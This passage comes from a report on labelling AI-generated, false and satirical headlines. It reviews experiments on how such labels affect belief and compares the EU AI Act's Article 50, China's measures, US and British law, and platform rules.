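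Earlier research on persuasion is mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes one experiment in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when the label named an AI as the author instead of a person. In another, people thought an AI source was less competent but were just as willing to follow or share its advice.

In an experiment in China, published in 2026, labelling posts as AI-generated made people worse at telling accurate posts from false ones. In spring 2024 the researchers showed 433 people eight short posts about health and food in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network. ChatGPT had written all of them, four accurate and four repeating known rumours. Some posts, chosen at random, carried a red notice at the top, "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI". Participants rated the posts' credibility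 from 1 to 5. The notice lowered ratings of the accurate posts by about 0.2 points and raised ratings of the false ones by roughly 0.7 points, judging from the published statistics.

The researchers suggest that people think of AI as objective, which makes false claims that sound factual more credible, and as cold, which makes careful explanations less credible. They also suggest that Chinese audiences view AI more favourably than Western ones. They did not test any of these explanations, but participants with more negative attitudes towards AI did penalise accurate posts more heavily.

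The choice of posts may also have mattered. The researchers had picked accurate posts that a test group found credible (above 3.5) and false ones that it doubted (between 1.5 and 2.5). If the notice made people less sure of their judgement, ratings of both kinds would move towards the middle of the scale, as they did. But that can't explain why false headlines lost credibility in Altay and Gilardi's experiment. The Chinese result needs repeating because it is so large and rests on only four false posts. Li, Yang and Yu found no significant overall effect of AI labels on credibility among 236 people, though a sample of that size could miss a small one.

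| Experiment | What people read | What the label said | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longoni and colleagues | COVID-19 headlines | An AI reporter wrote it | Less belief in true and false headlines |
| Altay and Gilardi | News headlines | AI generated it | Less belief in true and false headlines |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Arguments for a policy | An expert AI model wrote it | No significant difference |
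| Experiment in China | Short science posts | A check had detected AI | Less belief in true posts, more in false ones |

Much of the conflict probably comes from the difference between a headline and an argument. A headline makes a claim without evidence, so readers have little to judge it by except its source. A policy message gives reasons that readers can assess, and Gallegos and colleagues suggest that logical, factual writing is credible whoever wrote it. They had asked GPT-4o to use evidence and cite experts in its messages.

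Gallegos and colleagues used a more flattering label, which called the model an "expert". Each of their participants also read only one message and so had nothing to compare it with. In the experiments by Longoni and colleagues, the effect almost doubled when people saw both kinds of attribution.

Finally, a small effect is easy to miss. Gallegos and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of three points on a 100-point scale in support for a policy. On the same scale, Altay and Gilardi's labels lowered belief in headlines by about four points in the first experiment and two in the second. Each person in their experiments rated many headlines, which makes small effects easier to detect. The experiments with headlines are the better guide to a news feed. They suggest that labels slightly reduce belief in true and false items alike, at least in the United States and Britain.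 But attitudes may have changed since 2024, as people have become more used to reading machine-written text.

### "False" labels and the headlines without them

After the 2016 American election, Facebook began to mark some false stories "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". Most false stories had no tag, because fact-checkers can't check everything. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) examines how readers interpret a missing tag. Someone who sees warnings on some headlines may conclude that the others have passed a check.

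They first showed mathematically that this is a reasonable inference. A simplified version of their argument assumes that fact-checkers never make mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that a headline is true before the reader looks for a label, and *c* the share of false headlines that fact-checkers catch and label. Then:

chance that an unlabelled headline is true = *p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*))

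If half of all headlines are true and fact-checkers label half of the false ones, an unlabelled headline has a 67% chance of being true, up from 50%. If they label only a tenth, the chance is only 53%. Readers who think that fact-checkers check many headlines therefore have more reason to trust an unlabelled one, but they will trust it too much if they overestimate the number of checks.

Pennycook and colleagues tested Facebook's "Disputed" tag in 2017 with 5,271 Americans, who each rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some participants saw the tag on six of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. But among the participants who saw tags, the average rose to 0.229 for untagged false headlines and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. The increase per untagged headline was about a third as large as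 the decrease per tagged one. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing tag meant, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

The "Disputed" tag had a small effect. The table compares it with the other labels on headlines and gives each change in belief as a percentage of the rating scale's range.

| Label | Change in belief in the labelled headlines |
|---|---|
| "AI reporter" instead of "human reporter", seen separately (Longoni and colleagues) | −2.5% |
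| "AI reporter" instead of "human reporter", seen together (Longoni and colleagues) | −4.8% |
| "AI-generated", first experiment (Altay and Gilardi) | −4.2% |
| "AI-generated", second experiment (Altay and Gilardi) | −2.4% |
| "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" (Pennycook and colleagues) | −3.2% |
| "False" (Altay and Gilardi) | −11.6% |

Facebook's cautious wording worked no better than an AI label, which does not indicate whether a headline is accurate. Pennycook and colleagues thought many participants had either not noticed the tag or not understood it.

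They therefore ran a second experiment in 2019, using a red "FALSE" stamp across the picture and telling participants that Snopes had checked three-quarters of the headlines. The 1,568 participants were all willing to share political content online. One group saw no stamps, another saw "FALSE" stamps on three-quarters of the false headlines, and a third group saw those stamps as well as "TRUE" stamps on three-quarters of the true headlines. The table gives the share of headlines that people said they would consider sharing.

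| Headline | No stamps anywhere | Stamped | Unstamped, beside "FALSE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 29.8% | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| True | 40.9% | 46.0% | 44.5% |

The "FALSE" stamp almost halved willingness to share. It worked better on false headlines that suited the reader's politics, even though some earlier research had suggested that such corrections would make people believe the claim more firmly. However, people were more willing to share the false headlines that had no stamp, by about six percentage points.

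The stamps still did more good than harm overall. The rate was 16.1% for the three-quarters of false headlines that had stamps and 36.2% for the rest. That averages 21.1%, compared with 29.8% in the group without stamps. If those two rates stayed the same, the benefit would disappear once stamps covered fewer than about 32% of false headlines. A platform that labels very few false posts may be well below that level. During the riots after the Southport murders, only about one in 1,000 of the posts that the Center for Countering Digital Hate examined on X had a note. But readers who know how rarely anyone checks a post should infer much less from a missing label than people who have heard that Snopes checked 75% of the headlines.

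Adding "TRUE" stamps removed the implied truth effect and even reversed it slightly. If fact-checkers stamp what they find to be true as well as what they find to be false, a missing stamp means that nobody has checked. In the formula, *c* then applies equally to true and false headlines, so it cancels out and the chance stays at *p*. Fact-checkers must spend time confirming true stories, but this work helps readers. In the test of ChatGPT's fact-checks by DeVerna and colleagues, people gained most from learning that true headlines were true.

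AI labels could create a similar effect, because readers might assume that a careful human wrote an unlabelled post. Someone using a small open model to deceive can easily avoid the label, while someone who openly uses a commercial chatbot would get one. Altay and Gilardi tested for this effect and found no significant change in ratings of unlabelled headlines in either experiment. But the groups in their first experiment had only about 400 people each, so they could have missed an effect as small as the one Pennycook and colleagues measured with 5,271 people. People also seem to assume already that unlabelled headlines come from humans, so AI labels on other posts would do little to strengthen that assumption.

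A strong label does more damage than a mild one when it is wrong. Research that Altay and Gilardi cite found that people believed true articles less when a warning wrongly called them inaccurate. Even a checking tool that is right 90% of the time can flag more true headlines than false ones if few headlines are false, so platforms should use strong labels only when a person has made the decision or the software raises far fewer false alarms.

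### Labels on satire

R. Kelly Garrett, Shannon Poulsen and their Ohio State University colleagues, who surveyed Americans about The Babylon Bee's jokes, also compared several warnings on false social media posts. One said that fact-checkers had found the post inaccurate, one came from other users, and one said that the post came from a satirical site. They called the satire label "uniquely effective" in an article for Nieman Lab. It made people less likely to believe or share the story, and people also valued the warning.

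Garrett suspects that the satire label worked because it explained why somebody would publish an untrue story, which a "false" label doesn't do. He suggests that telling people a post was foreign propaganda might likewise work better than only calling it false. The satire label may also be easier to accept because it doesn't imply that the person who shared the joke was lying, though the experiment didn't separate these explanations.

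Facebook had tested a satire label a few years before the 2019 Nieman Lab article, and Google News had started to label some satirical content. The researchers mentioned both as encouraging signs, but a company trying a label isn't evidence that the label works on a real feed.

The label weakens satirists' jokes by announcing them. It also made people consider the source less credible. This hardly matters to The Onion, which doesn't want anyone to take its stories as fact, but it would be unfair to a newspaper whose whole site was labelled because of an occasional humour column.

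Hoaxers already defend their posts as satire, so a platform can't safely let pages choose the label themselves. It could reserve the label for posts whose joke a reader could recognise, and label other posts that claim to be satire as false. A reviewer would have to decide what counts as a joke, but this is easier than judging a headline out of context, because the reviewer can look at everything the page has posted.

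### What to write on a label, and where

Apple's notice that summarization may change a headline's meaning applies to every news summary, right or wrong, so it can't help a reader find the wrong ones. Other American researchers compared a general warning about false news with tags on individual headlines. The general warning modestly lowered belief in false headlines, and the tags lowered it somewhat more, with "Rated false" working better than "Disputed". Neither tag measurably reduced people's willingness to share, although the red stamp did in the experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, which explained the stamp to participants first.

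General advice about misinformation can also reduce belief in true news, according to research that Altay and Gilardi cite. Apple's footer, "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", is more useful than its warning in one respect. It names the task the software performed, so readers are less likely to assume that a machine invented the whole story.

The evidence favours specific wording. A false post should be labelled "false", with a short reason, whoever wrote it. An AI label should describe what the software did, and a satire label should name the satirist. The examples below apply these findings, though nobody has tested their exact wording.

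| Post | Weak label | Better label |
|---|---|---|
| Fake Tagesschau post about the chancellor's resignation | "AI-generated" | "False: he has not resigned, and the Tagesschau did not publish this" |
| Onion headline that somebody reposted as news | "Disputed" | "Satire from The Onion" |
| Accurate BBC headline that a phone has shortened | "AI-generated" | "BBC headline, shortened by Apple's software" |

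The timing of a label also matters. In an experiment with health messages, people thought worse of a source when they learned only afterwards that it had used AI than when it disclosed this at the start. But those told at the start remembered less of the message. A publisher that expects readers to find out is still better off telling them early.

Researchers have tested the placement of labels less than their wording. The red stamp covered part of the picture, while the tag that Pennycook and colleagues suspected many people had overlooked was in small type below the headline. The two experiments differed in other ways, so the stamp's stronger effect can't be attributed to its position alone. Labels can also be lost when a post is copied. Christopher Blair put his disclaimer in a corner of the picture, and somebody cropped it out. A platform should therefore put the label across the picture,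 next to the words of the headline, where cropping it would also remove part of the claim. It should also label copies of the post, because a reader who sees an unlabelled copy beside a labelled original might conclude that the copy had passed a check.

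## What do laws and platform rules require?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required some publishers to tell readers when a machine wrote certain kinds of text. China's rules go further, while the United States and Britain have no comparable general law.

Three headlines from earlier sections can serve as test cases, assuming that a model wrote all three and that each appeared in Europe today. The content farm CitizenWatchReport claimed that two American senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine. The satire model built by Horvitz, Do and Littman wrote "trump doubles down on prescription drug that can cause coronavirus". Google's Discover feed put "US reverses foreign drone ban" on an article that reported the opposite.

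### The European Union's two duties

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate rules for companies that supply AI systems ("providers") and for people and organisations that use them ("deployers"). The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, requires providers to mark their systems' output in a form that software can read. Deployers must tell the public when AI has written or altered text that they publish "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest".

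Both duties now apply in full. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July amendment also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output but did not delay the duty on deployers.

People who use AI only in their private lives are not deployers under the EU's AI Act, even if they post the results on social media. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that they become deployers once they regularly earn money from the activity. The owner of a content farm is therefore a deployer, but someone who posts one fake headline for fun is not.

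Two other documents fill in the details. The European Commission (2026) published guidelines in July on how it interprets Article 50, which are not binding. Independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign and follow to show that they comply. Applied to the test cases, the rules work out roughly like this:

| Headline | Hidden mark | Visible AI label |
|---|---|---|
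| Senators' hotels | Not required by the code for the headline alone | Required, unless a person checked the text and somebody takes responsibility for it |
| Trump and the drug | Not required by the code for the headline alone | Unclear for text, lighter duty for an evidently satirical picture |
| Drone ban | Not required by the code | Probably required |

None of these duties concerns truth. CitizenWatchReport could comply with Article 50 by adding "AI-generated" to its false headline and leaving it online.

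### The content farm

The claim about the senators is about politics, so the farm must label it unless an exception applies. The exception applies only if a person reviewed the text or an editor controlled it, and if somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The European Commission reads the first condition strictly. Reviewers have to know the subject and examine the substance, which includes at least checking the facts. Correcting the spelling or having a second AI system review the text is not enough. The name and contact details of whoever is responsible should also be easy to find.

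A dishonest farm could still claim the exception. Freshfields notes that the code requires a publisher to name the responsible person and document its review process, but not to keep a record of each review. The three Australian brothers whose company invented more than 50 authors could presumably have invented a reviewer too. An authority that doubted the claim would have to investigate how the site really worked.

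Much of what farms publish may also fall outside the rule. Under the guidelines, cultural developments are matters of public interest only if they may be a subject of public debate, so an invented story about a singer's late-night live video probably doesn't qualify. Text that farms published before 2 August needs no label, but text written earlier and published now does.

The hidden watermark helps even less, because the code requires one only in texts of at least 200 tokens, and headlines are far shorter. The Act itself sets no minimum length. In its guidelines, the Commission excludes very short outputs such as single words and image captions, but doesn't mention headlines, which are usually longer.

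Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the code also treats text in a PDF or Word file differently from text in a chat window. Because the file can hold a signed record of its origin, a provider must add one as well as a watermark. A headline copied out of the file loses that record.

A false headline that needs no label as text may need one if the farm turns it into a picture. The Act defines a deepfake as an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that resembles real people, organisations or events and would falsely appear authentic. ChatGPT's fake Tagesschau posts would probably qualify. Deepfakes need a visible label whatever their subject, even if an editor has approved them.

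### The joke

Article 50 has a lighter rule for satire, but it was written for pictures and recordings. If a deepfake is part of an evidently satirical work, its maker must still disclose it, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The European Commission gives the example of an altered image of a politician in a scene clearly meant to mock his policies.

The word "evidently" excludes much online satire. Viewers must be able to tell what the work is from its style, its setting or what they expect from the source, and ambiguous content gets the ordinary label. The realistic mugshot of Ethan Caldwell, the invented museum guide, would probably fail this test, even though its caption includes the word "satire". According to the guidelines, an image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower isn't a deepfake, because nobody would take it for real.

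The Commission expects satirists to consider the audience they can reasonably foresee, but not what strangers later do with the picture. Someone who crops the disclaimer out of a satirical picture and shares it may be responsible for the resulting confusion, but sharing a picture doesn't by itself make a person the deployer of the system that made it.

The rules are less clear for written jokes. The Commission applies the lighter rule only to deepfakes, which can't be text, so the headline about Trump would need either the full label or none, depending on whether it "informs the public". Orrick reads the guidelines as exempting text meant to entertain, but the final version has a narrower exemption. It exempts short texts that do not materially communicate knowledge, opinions or facts, and its example of exempt writing is a fantasy novel.

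"U.S. Asks Pugs If They Can Do Anything" would probably be exempt under that test. The Trump headline expresses an opinion about his advice during the pandemic, and the Commission defines satire as criticism through humour, so a strict authority could count the headline as text on a matter of public interest.

The safest course for a satirist is to have an editor choose and approve the jokes, as the Brown Noser did with the model's submissions. But the guidelines require human review to include at least fact-checking, which doesn't suit a headline that is meant to be false, and they give no example of written satire. An authority would probably accept an editor who had checked that readers would recognise the joke, though this is not guaranteed in any official text.

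### The platform's rewrite

In one of the Commission's examples, a newspaper's website must label an AI summary of a journalist's article about a town council's decision unless an editor has reviewed the summary. Google's headline about drones is a similar case. The same duty probably applies, because Google shows its Discover titles to many people and the headline concerns a change in trade policy, which is a matter of public interest.

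PCMag's editors had presumably checked the original article, but Google can't rely on that check. According to the guidelines, any substantive change that AI makes after an editor has signed off cancels the exception. A newspaper that checks an article and then lets a model rewrite its headline without checking it again also has to label the result.

A news summary that a chatbot generates only for the user who asked for it doesn't count as published. Apple's "Netanyahu arrested" summary caused more public trouble, but it probably doesn't count either, because each phone generates summaries for its owner alone. Apple labels its summaries anyway.

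When a label is required, the code allows one that is easy to overlook. According to Orrick, if a label would make short text hard to read, a company may instead put an indicator beside the text or show a notice at the start of the session. Google could perhaps comply with one notice above the whole feed, which would have the same weakness as Apple's general warning.

The EU also provides free, optional icons reading "AI generated" and "AI modified". Tests in several countries found that icons with such words were clearer than a plain "AI". Readers who saw "AI modified" on PCMag's headline would know that software had changed it, but not that the change had reversed the news.

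### Who enforces the European rules

National market surveillance authorities, which also check product safety, do most of the enforcement. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and AI built into the largest platforms and search engines. The AI Office would therefore probably handle Google's headlines, and a national authority would handle CitizenWatchReport. Anyone can file a complaint.

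The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized businesses. A content farm that earns €200,000 a year could be fined at most €6,000 for one infringement, or about 11 days' income, and the authority would first have to find its owner, who may live outside the EU. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined €3 billion. The fines are therefore a much stronger threat to Google than to the farm.

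The European Commission counted 266 signatories to the code in November. Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the section on hidden marks, but none of them is listed under the section on visible labels, which several Lithuanian and Greek news sites signed. X, TikTok and Apple are listed under neither section.

Signing the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is voluntary, and the code states that it adds no duties to those in the Act. Companies that do not sign must still obey the law, but they have to show in some other way that they do, and they can expect more questions from the authorities.

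The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to society. One suggested measure is to prominently mark realistic but false images, recordings and videos, whether or not AI made them. This would cover a counterfeit Tagesschau post made by hand, which the AI Act does not cover, but not a headline in plain text.

### China

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. They require both visible labels, such as a line of words at the start or end of a text, and hidden labels in a file's metadata. Unlike the AI Act, they also require social platforms to check uploaded files for hidden labels and to tell readers the result. A platform must mark a post as AI-generated if it finds a label, possibly AI-generated if only the user says it is, and suspected AI-generated if it detects other traces of AI.

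Users must declare AI-generated material when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label. The measures make no exception for satire or for material an editor has reviewed, so all three test headlines, including the joke, would need a label.

A short headline typed into a post has no file metadata, so to tell whether a machine wrote it, the platform would depend on the user's honesty or on detection software, which is unreliable at that length. Chinese police can also detain people for spreading rumours, a power that European authorities mostly lack, so they can act against a false headline without proving that a machine wrote it. They can use the same power against true reports that officials dislike.

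### The United States

American law protects many false headlines. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and rejected the idea that a statement loses constitutional protection just because it is false. The senators could sue for defamation, but as public figures they would have to prove that the farm knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was.

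Parody has even stronger protection. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a well-known preacher could not recover damages for emotional distress over a parody advertisement that no reasonable reader would have taken as fact.

A 2024 California law restricted deceptive AI-made election material and required parodies to carry a disclaimer. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris with a cloned voice, sued, and so did The Babylon Bee. A federal judge blocked most of the law in October 2024, partly because a disclaimer of the required size would have filled the screen of Kohls's video. He struck the law down in August 2025.

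Other state laws mostly don't cover written news. California's AI Transparency Act, scheduled to take effect in August 2026, requires large AI companies to mark images, video and audio, but not text. Election deepfake laws in more than 20 states also apply mainly to pictures and recordings. In early 2026, New York legislators proposed a bill closer to the European rule. It would require news organisations to label content substantially written by AI and have a person review it before publication.

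American courts have not settled whether Google could be liable for the headline its own model rewrote. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for what other people write, but at a hearing in 2023 Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the protection might not extend to text that AI generates.

A warning label may help the company more than the reader in such cases. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled against Mark Walters, a radio host who had sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely linked him to embezzlement. One reason was that ChatGPT had warned its user that it could make mistakes. Apple could make the same argument about its red notice, though someone glancing at a phone alert is less likely to have read a warning than someone testing a chatbot.

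### Britain

Britain's Online Safety Act makes it an offence to send a message that the sender knows to be false, with the intention of causing "non-trivial" psychological or physical harm. None of the three headlines would clearly qualify. The farm's owner wants advertising income, not harm, and may not care whether the claim about the senators is true. A satirist doesn't intend such harm, and Google's software doesn't know anything in the sense the offence requires.

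The UK's Online Safety Act mainly requires platforms, supervised by the regulator Ofcom, to deal with illegal content and protect children. It largely does not cover false news that is legal and reaches adults. The House of Commons committee that examined the Southport riots concluded that the Act would have made little difference to the spread of the false claims, even if it had been fully in force.

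Full Fact argues that British law lags behind the threat and that too many bodies share responsibility for it. It wants large platforms, search engines and AI systems to assess the risks they create, as the EU requires the largest platforms to do, and to label AI content consistently. It also wants AI systems to show their sources and how uncertain their answers are, particularly on health, politics and finance.

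That last proposal would help readers of the drone headline more than an AI label would, because they could see the contradiction from a visible link to PCMag's article and its original title. In Full Fact's poll, 66% of British adults thought the government was doing too little about AI-generated misinformation, and 9% thought it was doing the right amount.

### The platforms' own rules

Social networks' rules on AI apply mostly to pictures and sound. TikTok has required labels on realistic AI-made images, audio and video since 2023. YouTube introduced a similar rule in 2024 but exempted creators who use AI only to help write a script. Meta has labelled AI-generated media since 2024. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, describes the company's aim as helping people identify increasingly photorealistic material. X relies mainly on notes written by users. None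 of these rules, as introduced, would require an AI label on a false headline in plain text.

Platform rules on satire vary more. Facebook makes the label optional, but in April 2025 X began requiring parody accounts to start their names with a word such as "parody" or "fake". This is a sensible place for the notice because the name appears above every post and stays there in an ordinary repost, though a screenshot can still cut it off.

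Whether anyone checks a claim depends on the platform. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its partnership with professional fact-checkers in the United States and adopt user-written notes like those on X. TikTok kept its fact-checkers and added a similar notes system. Fact-checks and user notes can address false claims whether people or machines wrote them, but AI labels can't address those written by people.

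All these rules apply to users, and the companies enforce them by labelling, demoting or removing posts. A user can't have a headline that Google itself wrote demoted this way. The publisher can complain, as the BBC did to Apple, but then has to wait for the company to act.

### Do the rules bind only the honest?

One objection to labelling laws is that honest publishers will obey them while deceivers ignore them. A local newspaper that labels its model-written summaries of council meetings may lose some readers' trust, while a content farm that ignores the rule loses nothing unless somebody catches it. When Google signed the European code in July, it warned that more regulatory complexity could work against Europe's own goals of competitiveness and simplification, according to PPC Land.

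Supporters can answer that the hidden mark doesn't depend on the user's honesty, because the AI company adds it. Someone who uses a commercial chatbot to write false articles will leave a watermark unless they remove it. The code guarantees journalists and fact-checkers free access to detection tools. It also requires companies to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, Freshfields reports. This would remove one of the main practical obstacles to checking a suspicious article, the need to run each company's test in turn.

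The rule doesn't require a label from a newspaper that checks its machine-written text and takes responsibility for it, so most of the burden falls on publishers that don't check. It also lets authorities act against a content farm without ruling on whether its stories are true, a judgement many people would not want a government to make.

The hidden mark and the visible label both work better for articles than for headlines. A headline escapes the hidden mark, and so can any text written with an open model. The visible label depends on the content farm cooperating, or on an investigator having time to pursue a site that may owe a few thousand euros. Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, expects the rules to improve transparency and accountability but not to deal with the wider threats to European democracies alone. Among the three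 test cases, the rules are most likely to change what Google does, because it has a known address, a large turnover and a regulator with the power to fine it.
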